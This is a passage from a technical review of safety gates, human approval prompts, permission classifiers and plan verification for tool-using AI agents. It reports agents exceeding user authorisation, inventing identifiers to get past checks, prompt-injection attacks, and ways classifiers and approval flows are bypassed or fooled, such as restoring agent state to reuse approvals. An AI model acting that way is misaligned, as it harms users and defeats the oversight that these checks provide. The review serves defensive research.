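An agent reads the refusal before choosing its next step, so blocking one call can change all the later ones. Ray imagines two agents that behave identically without a gate, but after a refusal one stops and the other attempts a new violation. The two look the same in recordings made without a gate, so those recordings can't show how well a gate will work. To find that out, the firm would have to run its assistant with the gate switched on.

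Ray did this with a small agent on AgentDojo, using 949 runs for each condition:

| Judge in the gate | Calls blocked | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 4.7% | 25.4% |
| 7-billion-parameter model | 12% | 3.2% | 24.3% |
| 3-billion-parameter model | 78% | 0.4% | 18.0% |

The smaller judge prevented most attacks by blocking most calls. The larger judge's effect on attacks was too small to distinguish from chance. In a separate comparison of 389 matched runs, 29 attacks succeeded only without the larger judge's gate, but 22 others succeeded only with it. Ray concludes that the gate caused some attacks to succeed by changing what the agent did next, though ordinary variation between runs may explain some of these successes.

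### Two gates for customer service

Two studies from 2026 measured gates that use fixed rules instead of a judge. Both used τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers under a written policy. Its airline tools carry out many requests that the policy forbids. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) found that 78% of the failures observed there left the database in the wrong state without an error message.

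Four short programs check proposed changes against the database and block ineligible cancellations, wrong baggage charges, changes to the number of passengers, and changes to records the agent hasn't read.

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) derives the rules from the written policy. A language model proposes rules once, in advance, and ordinary code repairs or rejects those that couldn't work. Without these checks, more than half of the rules could never have worked. During a run, the gate takes its facts only from tool results and the customer's own messages, so the agent can't get a call through by claiming that the customer agreed. Each customer confirmation covers only one change.

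| Study | Setting | Success without gate | Success with gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues | airline, GPT-4o mini | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| Reddy and colleagues | airline, GPT-5.2 | 61.2% | 71.6% |
| Reddy and colleagues | shop, eight tasks | 62.5% | 57.8% |
| Yu and colleagues | airline, Gemma 4 26B | 39.2% | 47.6% |
| Yu and colleagues | airline, Llama 3.3 70B | 22.8% | 46.8% |
| Yu and colleagues | shop, Gemma 4 26B | 52.4% | 50.2% |

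The gates improved success on the airline tasks because a forbidden change usually ruins the task, while a refusal gives the agent another chance. Reddy and colleagues repeated the GPT-4o mini test with new random seeds and got almost the same gain. The gain for Gemma and both losses in the shop could be due to chance. Gates also made agents more consistent. The share of tasks that GPT-4o mini completed on all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%.

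NOMOS cut the share of Gemma's changes that broke the policy from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop. The 66.3% figure depends on a strict reading of the policy. It drops to 36.8% if one confirmation may cover several changes announced together. The agent also made fewer changes to airline bookings, 116 with the gate compared with 353 without it.

The shop's tools already reject many forbidden changes, so Reddy and colleagues consider a gate there mostly redundant. NOMOS still prevented violations in the shop, because 84% of its refusals there were for changes the customer hadn't confirmed, and a tool that checks only the order can't detect a missing confirmation.

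Both gates use very little compute because neither calls a language model. NOMOS takes about 3 microseconds per decision. Yu and colleagues also tried replacing it with a language model that read the whole conversation before each change. This added 347 model calls across 250 conversations, which took 74% longer on average, and task success did not differ significantly.

A fixed rule that is wrong repeats the same error every time it applies. In an audit, only 2 of the 42 calls that the baggage program blocked were real violations. NOMOS turned the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" into a rule that also stopped customers from upgrading their cabin, which the policy allows. Reddy and colleagues' gates also let a call through if the gate's own code crashes, which avoids some false refusals but makes the gates unsound.

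How much these checks disrupt legitimate work depends heavily on the job. Yu and colleagues also tested NOMOS against AgentDojo's planted instructions. In the banking tasks, the attack success rate fell from 46.5% to zero, while the share of tasks the agent completed when nobody was attacking fell from 79.2% to 70.8%. In the tasks set in Slack, a workplace messaging service, the attack success rate fell from 70.5% to zero, but task completion fell from 90.5% to 14.3%. The Slack rules block messages to any person or channel the user hasn't named, and much ordinary Slack work involves names the agent finds by reading.

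Even the zero for banking needs a qualification, because in 8 of 288 attacked runs the agent made a payment that the attack had prompted. The rules allowed these payments because the customer had paid the recipient before.

### Permitted steps that lead to a dead end

A gate can approve every step and still let the agent reach a point where it can't finish its task. Suppose the firm limits payments to 2,000 euros a day, and the assistant's task is to pay whatever is due today. It has two approved invoices, one for 600 euros due next week and one for 1,500 euros due today.

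1. It proposes to pay the 600 euros. The day's total would be 600, so the gate allows it.
2. It proposes to pay the 1,500 euros. The total would be 2,100, so the gate blocks it.

The agent now has no permitted call that would pay the second invoice today, though it could have paid that invoice by paying it first. To block the first payment, the gate would have had to interfere with a run that obeyed the limit, and the limit doesn't cover due dates. A checker with the whole plan could have rejected this order of payments before any money moved.

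Agents on τ²-bench run into the same problem. The shop allows only one modification per order, so an agent that changes the items first can't change the delivery address afterwards. Yu and colleagues found that agents failed to change the address with or without the gate, and they attribute the slightly lower success in the shop to such problems.

Sometimes the rules block the assistant whatever order it acts in. The language model in NOMOS turned an instruction to authenticate the customer before doing anything else into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two tools that authenticate customers. NOMOS detects this and exempts those tools, but it checks for such deadlocks one rule at a time, so two rules can still block each other. If one of the firm's rules required approval before the assistant read an invoice, and another required it to read the invoice before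 asking for approval, the assistant could never start. Schneider showed that monitors working together enforce all their policies at once. That remains true here, because an assistant that can't start breaks neither rule.

Even when there is a permitted way to finish, the agent may not find it. On one airline task, Reddy and colleagues' gates repeatedly blocked the agent and returned the reason, but the agent still failed all five attempts.

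## Does pausing for review before risky actions work?

A gate can allow a call, block it, or pause the run and ask a person. The invoice assistant already asks a person when it calls `get_approval`, but only if its plan includes that call, and the faulty plan skips it for urgent invoices. (Ten of the 18 workflows that Xavier and colleagues checked had no human step.) The assistant can't skip a pause that the gate imposes. The pause can still fail if the software restarts the run incorrectly or the reviewer approves something dangerous.

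### The steps of a pause

Suppose the gate stops Tuesday's payment of invoice 1042 for review.

1. The gate decides whether the call needs a person. LangChain's *human in the loop*, a guide for developers who build agents, has them list the tools that need review. They can add a test on the arguments, so that `pay` pauses only above 500 euros. A rating of each tool's reversibility would be a good basis for the list.
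2. The framework saves the state of the run in a database and waits. The wait can last a minute or a month.
3. The reviewer sees the exact call and its expected effects: a payment of 900 euros for invoice 1042, the account that will receive it, and the fact that nobody has approved it.
4. The reviewer approves, edits or rejects the call. The gate ties an approval to those arguments, so it doesn't cover a different amount or account.
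5. The framework loads the saved state and continues. An approved payment runs once. After a rejection, the assistant receives the reason and chooses another step.

The gate should take the details in step 3 from the call itself, because an agent misled by an attacker may describe the payment wrongly. Step 4 often fails too. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) found that in four of the eight agent runtimes they could measure, the call that ran could differ from the one the reviewer had approved. European payment rules, by contrast, already tie a payer's approval to the amount and the payee.

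A payment can go through even after the manager rejects it. LangChain warns that its software repeats the test from step 1 when the run resumes. Suppose the firm reviews only payments that the assistant proposes after office hours, and the test uses the current time. The assistant proposes a payment at eight in the evening, and the manager rejects it at nine the next morning. The repeated test runs during office hours, so it no longer triggers a review, and the software ignores the rejection. The test should therefore depend only on things that can't change during the wait.

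### Side effects that happen twice

LangChain explains that its framework, LangGraph, resumes a paused run from the start of the step that contained the pause, not from the line where it stopped. If one step records an invoice in the ledger, asks the manager and then pays, the ledger gets a second entry when the manager answers. Developers can avoid this by putting side effects after the pause or in a separate step, or by making them safe to repeat. LangChain also advises them to read outside information again after a long pause, which would reveal if a supplier had changed its bank account.

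Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, tested how five agent frameworks resume a run. CrewAI is documented to continue without repeating completed work, but it reran completed steps, including their side effects. After a process crashed, LangGraph repeated work it had already recorded. Khan also had several processes resume the same paused run at once. In 36 of 40 test settings, every process carried out the approved action every time, so a payment approved once could have been made several times. Khan's fix requires each process to claim the approval in a shared database before acting, and only one claim can succeed.

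Banks and other services often require a unique reference with each request. If a program crashes and resends a request, the bank recognises the reference and doesn't pay twice. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) show in *ACRFence* why this protection fails when a language model writes the request. In their example, an agent transfers 500 dollars to Bob, and then a service that Bob controls returns a malformed receipt that crashes the agent. The framework restores the agent to its state before the transfer. The agent makes up a new reference when it retries, so the bank treats the request as a new payment and sends Bob another 500 dollars. In tests with a simulated bank, the bank paid twice in all ten runs with a restore and in none of the ten without one.

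Restoring an agent to an earlier state can also bring back a used approval. Suppose a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data, and the agent deletes it. A dishonest employee then rewinds the agent to the moment after the approval and tells it to delete another customer's data. The second deletion succeeded in both attempts when the server checked only that the approval was genuine, but failed when the server kept a list of used approvals.

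ACRFence, the remedy that Zheng and colleagues propose, keeps a log of irreversible calls outside the agent. After a restore, a language model compares each new call with the log:

- If the call repeats an old one with a new reference, ACRFence returns the old result without running the call.
- If the intent differs, for instance because the recipient has changed, it blocks the call until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the run.
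- If the call would reuse a spent approval, it warns the agent beforehand.

Zheng and colleagues have tested the attacks but not yet built the remedy, and the model that compares the calls could make mistakes. A simpler remedy for invoices is to have ordinary code derive the reference from the invoice number, so that every attempt to pay invoice 1042 carries the same reference.

### How often people stop a dangerous call

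Much of the evidence about reviewers comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which used to ask its users before most commands and edits. In August 2026, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default. In this mode, a classifier (a second language model) judges the agent's tool calls instead. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) presents Anthropic's tests of its own product in support of the change.

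Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are probably safe. To find out how people respond to unsafe ones, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, which never ran.

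Testers refused only 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers refused just six commands that the classifier allowed, so using both would have stopped 943. Testers also became less likely to refuse dangerous commands as prompts accumulated, with the refusal rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Willison (2026), a programmer commenting on the post in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that people tire of confirming commands. He also notes that the classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection.

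Reviewers were much more capable in two independent studies. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email and travel. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them harmful. The table gives the results for people who judged every request. For Hossain and colleagues' study, it includes only those who saw a plain prompt.

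| Study | Reviewers | Requests per person | Bad requests per person | Bad requests stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 testers | varied, over 50 for some | 1 | 13.6% |
| Yan | 34 lay people | 18 | 7 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 20 volunteers | 12 | 6 | 45.0% |

The different settings probably explain much of the gap between the studies. In the two smaller studies, reviewing was the participants' only job and bad requests were common. Anthropic's testers had code to write and faced one bad command among many routine ones, which is closer to how people use agents, but they had no data of their own to lose. Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because even early in a session the testers missed about 83% of the bad commands.

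Yan's participants may also have approved some actions because they liked them. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, although nobody had asked it to. Only 12 let it buy travel insurance for $12.

Showing participants fewer prompts didn't clearly help. For a second group in Yan's study, a model approved eight of the actions automatically and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. This group stopped 53.9% of the actions that went too far. A third group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant asked about an action that went too far, they approved it two-thirds of the time. Overall, this group stopped only about 40% of such actions, so setting their own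 rules didn't make them stricter.

People who find the prompts tiresome can also switch them off. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a 2026 paper on agents and file systems, links 80 of 290 incident reports to automatic approval. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cautions that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver, so software shouldn't treat them as permission for similar actions later.

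More experienced users seem to supervise differently. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users automatically approved actions more often, but also interrupted the agent more often.

### What the reviewer sees

Even an attentive reviewer can lack the facts needed to judge an action. In one of Hossain and colleagues' scenarios, a user asks an agent to go through suppliers' invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the individual invoice entries into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then requests approval to send this file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look fine, and only the earlier copying step shows what is wrong.

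Hossain and colleagues gave four groups of 20 people different versions of the approval prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| a short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| the exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| the arguments, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
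| the same facts, with the combined effect stated in a sentence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

More information helped, although it more than doubled the time per decision. The benefit of adding the sentence about the combined effect is less certain. After adjustment for other factors, the estimated reduction in harmful approvals was about 8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 20-point reduction to a 4-point increase. The sentence didn't help when the harm depended on a chain of several steps, where the two versions with more information each let through 7 of 30 harmful requests.

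Commands are particularly hard to judge from an approval prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of `python3 setup.py`. A user who approves this command permits whatever the script contains, but the prompt doesn't show the script's contents.

### A classifier instead of a person

Anthropic described its classifier in March 2026, in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Reading files and editing those inside the project don't need its approval. Most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go through two stages:

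1. The model gives a one-word verdict, with an instruction to block when in doubt. If it allows the call, the call runs.
2. If it blocks the call, the model considers the same information again and reasons before it decides.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve something dangerous, or tool results, where an attacker might have hidden instructions. As a result, if the agent tries to cancel job `abc123`, the classifier can't check whether the agent looked up that ID or invented it. When the classifier blocks a call, the agent tries another approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

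Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and misses on 52 real cases where an agent overstepped its instructions.

| | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but also lets through more of the dangerous calls. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly labelled the action as dangerous but wrongly marked it as approved by the user. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" hasn't agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the history of a shared project. Under the stricter standard in Anthropic's current documentation, the user has to name both the action and what makes it dangerous, such as the branch.

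In the March report, Anthropic warned that auto mode shouldn't replace careful human review of high-stakes systems. The August experiment doesn't contradict this, because it measured how people usually review commands, not how well they can review them when they're careful.

Anthropic's data from real use also support the classifier, but less strongly. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences between users or their tasks may explain part of the gap. In a commissioned test of prompt injection, none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the latest Claude models with permission checks off, so the classifier had almost nothing to prevent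 in that test.

Independent tests on ambiguous requests gave much worse results. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that auto mode missed 81% of actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. More than a third of the actions that changed something were edits inside the project, which never reached the classifier. The classifier also missed 70% of the unauthorised actions it did judge. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to the kind of work tested and don't regard the two figures as contradictory.

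*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines why such checks fail, using the same tasks. The checker in Claude Code approved 54% of the forbidden actions, the one in OpenAI's Codex 93%, and the one in Alibaba's Qwen Code 80%. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files. The benchmark allowed it to delete only that user's files, but the request didn't mention this limit. Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in any tool's output.

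When Yang and colleagues added the missing rules to the requests, the checkers missed only 8% to 26% of the same actions and blocked fewer permitted ones. When the agents repeated the tasks with the rules stated, they proposed no forbidden action in 384 runs. Stronger checker models made no such difference. A person who reviews their own agent has an advantage because they know whose files they meant.

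Even with the rules stated, Codex's checker approved some actions that it had rated as poorly authorised. It did this 16 times in one set of tests, and in nearly every case it remarked that the damage would be small or reversible. The bookkeeping firm wouldn't want a checker to approve a change to a supplier's bank details for that reason.

### One plan or many calls

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it changes anything. According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that people pay more attention to plans, but it doesn't measure how well they judge them. A user may reject a safe plan because they prefer a different design, or approve a dangerous one. To compare accuracy, researchers would have to plant the same faults in plans and in individual permission requests, then count how many people found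 them in each.

*Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, a small 2025 study, tested how accurately people judged plans but didn't compare plans with calls. The model's explanations made people more accurate but hardly changed how much they trusted the model. Letting the model refine its plan could increase trust without any real improvement in its planning. A reviewer may therefore approve a plan partly because of how the model presents it.

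*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, a 2026 analysis of approval designs, finds that plans and displays of file changes give reviewers the most information, while most prompts in commercial products show a single raw command. In the invoice assistant's six-line plan, a reviewer can notice the words `and not inv.urgent` before the first payment. Someone who reviews individual calls sees only separate payments and has to know that each one needed an approval.

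The two kinds of review also fail differently. Suppose a reviewer of calls stops each unapproved payment with a probability of 13.6%, independently of the others. On average, the number of unapproved payments that go out before the reviewer stops one is

1/0.136 − 1 ≈ 6.4

The plan's reviewer has one chance to find the fault before the agent pays any invoices. If the reviewer misses it, the agent could pay all 200 of the year's large, urgent invoices without approval.

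Approving a plan also doesn't cover what the agent decides later. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a study of agents as daily assistants, people edit the steps of a plan in advance, but the agent fills in the details of each call only when it reaches that step. Someone who approves "pay the supplier" hasn't seen the account number. In Claude Code, approving a plan can reduce later review, because the menu option that approves it may also switch the session to auto mode. If the user started the session with permission checks disabled, that option turns off all further prompts.

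Some users review only certain calls by hand. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories published by Anthropic, describes an engineer who leaves most work to the classifier but checks every call when the agent works on live infrastructure. Two others insist on reviewing messages to colleagues before the agent sends them. A firm that pays 10,000 invoices a year handles about 40 each working day. If one in ten exceeds 500 euros, the manager reviews about four payments a day under rule A instead of 40, which leaves time to open each invoice and compare the account number with the supplier's records.

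## What is gained by combining plan verification with checks during the run?

A check during the run can stop a forbidden payment, but it doesn't show the assistant how to finish its job. A verified plan does, though the proof is of little use if the assistant then departs from the plan. Several systems therefore combine the two. The most thorough is Soteria, released in November 2026 by He and colleagues at Princeton University and the data company Snowflake.

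### How Soteria handles a task

First, a language model drafts tool contracts and policy formulas from the written policy, and the researchers correct them by going through the policy clause by clause. The system also needs smaller plans for standard procedures, such as cancelling a booking, and the verifier checks these plans in advance.

Given a task, a model writes a plan made of states and transitions. A state is a stage of the procedure. A transition leads to the next state and makes at most one tool call, and it may have a guard, which is a condition that must be true before the agent can take it. In this form, the corrected invoice plan looks like this:

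| State | Guard | Call | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| read | none | `read_invoice` | check |
| check | amount > 500 | none | ask |
| check | amount ≤ 500 | none | pay |
| ask | none | `get_approval` | answer |
| answer | yes | none | pay |
| answer | no | none | refused |
| pay | none | `pay` | receipt |
| receipt | none | `send_receipt` | done |

The run then goes as follows.

1. Before any tool runs, the verifier checks every path for broken contracts, dead ends and breaches of policy, using verification conditions. If the plan fails, the model gets the error and tries again, up to eight times. If no attempt passes completely, Soteria uses the best partly verified plan and warns the agent about the rules it couldn't prove.
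2. The agent receives the plan as a flowchart. As results arrive, Soteria removes the branches that no longer apply. The agent may still call any tool it likes.
3. A monitor, which is Soteria's gate, checks each call before it runs.
4. After a block, the agent gets the reason, along with the steps that remain in the plan.
5. After each call that runs, the monitor compares the result with the tool's contract. If they disagree, the run stops, because the proof relied on that contract. When the agent finishes, the monitor looks for unmet obligations, such as a receipt still to be sent.

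Suppose the assistant reads urgent invoice 1042 and proposes to pay it at once, against its plan. The monitor blocks the payment, and the flowchart shows the next step is to ask the manager.

Soteria also has a strict mode, which allows only the calls in the plan. In an example from He and colleagues, a customer wants to cancel one reservation and look up another. The strict mode blocks the harmless lookup if the plan doesn't include it, while the ordinary mode allows it.

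### Results on 207 tasks

The researchers tested Soteria on 50 airline tasks and 114 shop tasks from τ²-bench, and on 43 tasks from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long jobs with files, documents and other software. They compared it with no guardrail, a language model that judged each call, and two rule-based monitors, including AgentSpec. A run counted as a success only if the agent completed the task without breaking a rule. The table gives the success rate of the best alternative, then Soteria's.

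| Model | Airline | Shop | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 50.0% → 60.0% | 20.2% → 35.1% | 2.3% → 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0% → 62.0% | 38.6% → 45.6% | 2.3% → 16.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% → 70.0% | 31.6% → 56.1% | 4.7% → 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0% → 88.0% | 46.5% → 90.4% | 11.6% → 18.6% |

The gains range from 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points. The smallest is the difference between two and four tasks out of 43. No run with Soteria broke a rule, while at most 93% of runs with any alternative were free of violations.

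The count of zero violations is less impressive than it looks, because the monitor enforces the same formulas that the researchers used to count violations. Those formulas also don't capture the whole policy. The airline's policy sets compensation at $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one, but the formula accepts either amount in both cases. The shop's 33 formulas refer only to tool calls, so they don't require the customer to confirm a change. Missing confirmations were the main problem that Yu and colleagues' gate caught in the same shop. While auditing their results, He and colleagues also corrected some formulas and added others.

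The definition of success matters most on Toolathlon, where the rules require, for example, that the agent list a directory before writing a file and read the file back afterwards. Opus without a guardrail completed 30.2% of these tasks, but only 11.6% without breaking a rule. With Soteria, it completed 18.6%. Haiku also completed more tasks without Soteria, so someone who cared only about finished work would have preferred the unguarded agents on this benchmark.

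Writing the formulas took a few hours per benchmark, mostly spent reading the policy and checking the model's drafts. On the airline tasks, Opus cost more with Soteria ($0.80 per task) than without a guardrail ($0.32), because Soteria writes a new plan after every customer message. On Toolathlon, where each task needs only one plan, Soteria was cheaper ($0.43 compared with $0.97).

### Why verifying the plan left violations

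He and colleagues also added the parts of Soteria one at a time, on the airline tasks.

| Version | GPT-5.4 mini: violations | GPT-5.4 mini: success | Gemini 3 Flash: violations | Gemini 3 Flash: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 13 | 44% | 27 | 32% |
| Plan verification added | 10 | 46% | 24 | 32% |
| Pre-verified smaller plans added | 12 | 50% | 22 | 38% |
| Monitor added | 0 | 60% | 0 | 62% |

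Verifying the plan removed only three violations for each model. A difference that small could be chance, since the unguarded agent's violation count had a standard deviation of about four across five repeats of the airline test.

The remaining violations could have come from plans that never passed the verifier or from agents that departed from plans that did. The smaller plans mostly solved the first problem. With them, 65 of 68 plans passed, compared with 38 of 60 without them, because the model only had to combine finished procedures instead of writing out every step. But the violations hardly changed, so most of them probably came from agents that didn't follow their plans.

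Gemini completed 62% of the tasks both before and after He and colleagues added the monitor. Without the monitor, more than a third of the completed tasks involved a violation.

### What the plan adds to the monitor

If the monitor alone accounts for the lack of violations, the plan is worthwhile only if it helps the agent finish. The experiment doesn't test this directly because it has no version with the monitor but without the plan, though AgentSpec is close to such a version. In the five repeated airline tests with GPT-5.4 mini, Soteria averaged 50.8% success and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. However, Soteria had only three planning retries in that comparison. It reached 60% in the main test, where it had eight.

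*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor that works without a plan on airline, shop and telephone-company tasks. The researchers wrote the rules in Lean and proved that the monitor's decisions match the rules' formal meaning. No forbidden call got through with any of five Qwen models. Task success was 70.9% with the monitor and its explanations and 72.7% without them, not a significant difference. A language model that judged the runs against the full written policy still flagged 6.5% of them, down from 9.7%.

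The best evidence for the plan comes from Opus's results on the shop tasks. Without a guardrail, Opus made the kind of change the customer needed in only 57% of the tasks that called for one, and it handed 23 tasks to human staff. In one of those 23, the customer needed an exchange, and Opus spent eleven calls looking up the customer, the order and the products before handing it to staff. With Soteria's plan, it completed the same exchange in eleven calls. A monitor can't fix this kind of failure, because there is no forbidden call to block.

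A plan may also help an agent recover from a refusal. In their survey, Dantas and colleagues describe a study in which a monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Many got stuck inventing customer identifiers to get past the checks. The survey calls this loss of completed tasks the "verifier tax". The evidence for it comes from one study of two fairly small models, and the monitor in *LEANGUARD* caused no such collapse even without a plan, so the loss isn't inevitable.

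Sankar and colleagues also tried to repair blocked calls automatically. Their program looks for a similar call and proves that the rules allow it. If an account has spent 60 of a 100-unit budget, for instance, the program can reduce a proposed payment of 70 to 40. It found a repair for 88 of 252 recorded refusals caused by a wrong argument, typically in 2 milliseconds. The researchers haven't yet used it in live runs. The bookkeeping firm would also need to say which changes are acceptable, because a supplier who is owed 70 euros may object to being paid 40.

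### What VeriGuard and RefineAct check

*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) also combines a proof before the run with checks during it, but the proof covers the policy's code instead of the agent's plan. A language model turns a written security request into a Python function and a set of formal conditions. The system tests the function, then uses the Nagini verifier to prove that it meets the conditions. During the run, the function decides whether to allow each proposed action.

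The function needs arguments, such as the amount of a payment, which another language model extracts from the agent's records. If that model extracts 90 euros instead of 900, even a verified function will approve the payment.

On a benchmark of four kinds of attack, VeriGuard reduced the average success rate of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 51.9% to zero. The proof's contribution is unclear because the rate had already reached zero before the researchers added that step. A language model that judged the actions directly also stopped every attack, but the agent then completed only 40.2% of its tasks, compared with 63.3% with VeriGuard.

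VeriGuard's results depended heavily on how it responded to a violation. When it only blocked the offending tool call, the agent completed 44.6% of its tasks. When it told the agent which rule it had broken and asked for a new plan, without blocking the call, the agent completed 62.1%, but 11.9% of attacks succeeded. Doing both gave the 63.3% completion rate with no successful attacks. As with Soteria, the safety came from blocking, while the guidance helped the agent finish its tasks.

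*RefineAct* (Batole, Khomh and Rajan, 2026) starts from the user's request, so nobody has to write a policy. A language model translates the request into a goal in the logic language Prolog, then writes a list of steps with conditions for each. Before the run, Prolog checks only that these are well formed. During the run, it checks that earlier steps have established what the next call needs and looks for dangerous text such as `rm -rf /`, which deletes everything on a disk.

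The paper's example shows why checking a plan's form isn't enough. The user asks to transfer $500 to Alice if the balance exceeds $1,000. The plan makes the agent look up the balance first, but the transfer's only precondition is that the balance is known. If the balance were $600, only the user could stop the payment, by refusing to confirm it.

On 144 simulated tasks, RefineAct reduced the share with a safety failure from 77% to 39% and raised the average helpfulness score from 1.0 to 1.9 out of 3. Part of the gain may come from better planning, since a stronger model, o1, wrote the plans. RefineAct flagged 292 of the 1,081 proposed actions for revision, and for 68% of these the agent found an acceptable action within three attempts. When the agent doesn't find one, it may take its last proposed action anyway, so RefineAct isn't sound.

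The table also includes Tether, the monitor for shell commands. Sistla and colleagues have a language model try to prove in Lean that, for traces of any length, the policy has a desired property, such as keeping secret data away from the agent.

| System | Checked before the run | Checked during the run | Response to a failed check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soteria | the plan, against reviewed rules | each call, against the same rules | block, and show the remaining steps |
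| VeriGuard | the policy's code | each action, with arguments that a model extracts | block, and ask for a new plan |
| Tether | the policy's rules | the effects of each command | withhold the effects |
| RefineAct | the form of the goal and plan | each call, against the plan | ask for up to three revisions, then possibly proceed |

Only Soteria would reject the faulty invoice plan before the run. VeriGuard and Tether could prove that a policy forbids unapproved payments, but the fault would appear only when the assistant tried to make such a payment.

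### Whole plans and open-ended tasks

Dantas and colleagues conclude that no study they surveyed is both sound over whole plans and able to handle the open-ended plans that agents make as they go. They consider VeriGuard the closest. Their main search ended in May 2026, before Soteria appeared. When they repeated it in September, they found ten eligible papers the first had missed.

That conclusion is right about dead ends and rules like B, which require foresight, but it is too pessimistic about safety rules. A gate that judges every call correctly can enforce rule A over a whole run without any plan.

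Soteria reduces this gap by planning again after each message from the customer. Its plans can't contain loops between states, though, and people must prepare the rules and contracts in advance. A plan can leave a decision, such as which flight to choose, to a language model, but the verifier then assumes the answer will meet a stated condition. Soteria checks that condition during the run and stops if the model repeatedly fails to meet it. If the agent departs from the plan, the monitor still enforces rule A, but the proof that a receipt follows every payment no longer applies.

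Dantas and colleagues also list verified replanning as an open problem. Soteria solves only part of it, because after a block it offers the agent the remaining steps of the old plan. If none of those steps fits, the agent has to improvise.

### Correcting rules and contracts with finished traces

A proof or a gate is only as good as the rules behind it, and finished traces can show where those rules are wrong. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) describes this as an update. Let Π be the set of rules, S the set of tests and F the failures found in round t:

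Πₜ₊₁ = Πₜ ∪ Repair(Fₜ)

Sₜ₊₁ = Sₜ ∪ Fₜ

Suppose the firm's traces show that the assistant paid invoice 1041 twice, which rule A allows. The firm adds a rule that each invoice gets at most one payment, and keeps the trace as a test case that should fail under the new rule. It then has to verify its stored plans again, because the old proofs don't cover the new rule.

The formula only adds rules, but some rules need loosening, such as the one that stopped airline customers from upgrading their cabin. So the firm should also keep clean traces that every new version must accept.

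The firm can test a rule on old traces without running the agent. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) replays recorded attacks under several versions of a policy and finds that the result depends as much on what the traces record as on what the rule language can express.

The firm can also look for failures before real invoices cause them. *PROBE* (2026) trains a small model to provoke an agent into breaking its rules over a long conversation. The firm can then use the resulting traces to test the repaired agent. But over 90% of the agent's calls in these conversations were searches, so they didn't test the rules about bookings, including some of the most serious rules.

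Traces can also improve tool contracts. In *Contract2Tool*, Babu and Iyer (2026) had language models infer contracts for 100 artificial tools. The documentation for a calendar search might describe its output as a list of events, while the next tool needs the identifier of one event. A trace that records the state before and after the search shows that the identifier becomes available. Failed calls can suggest missing preconditions, though the experiments mainly used successful calls.

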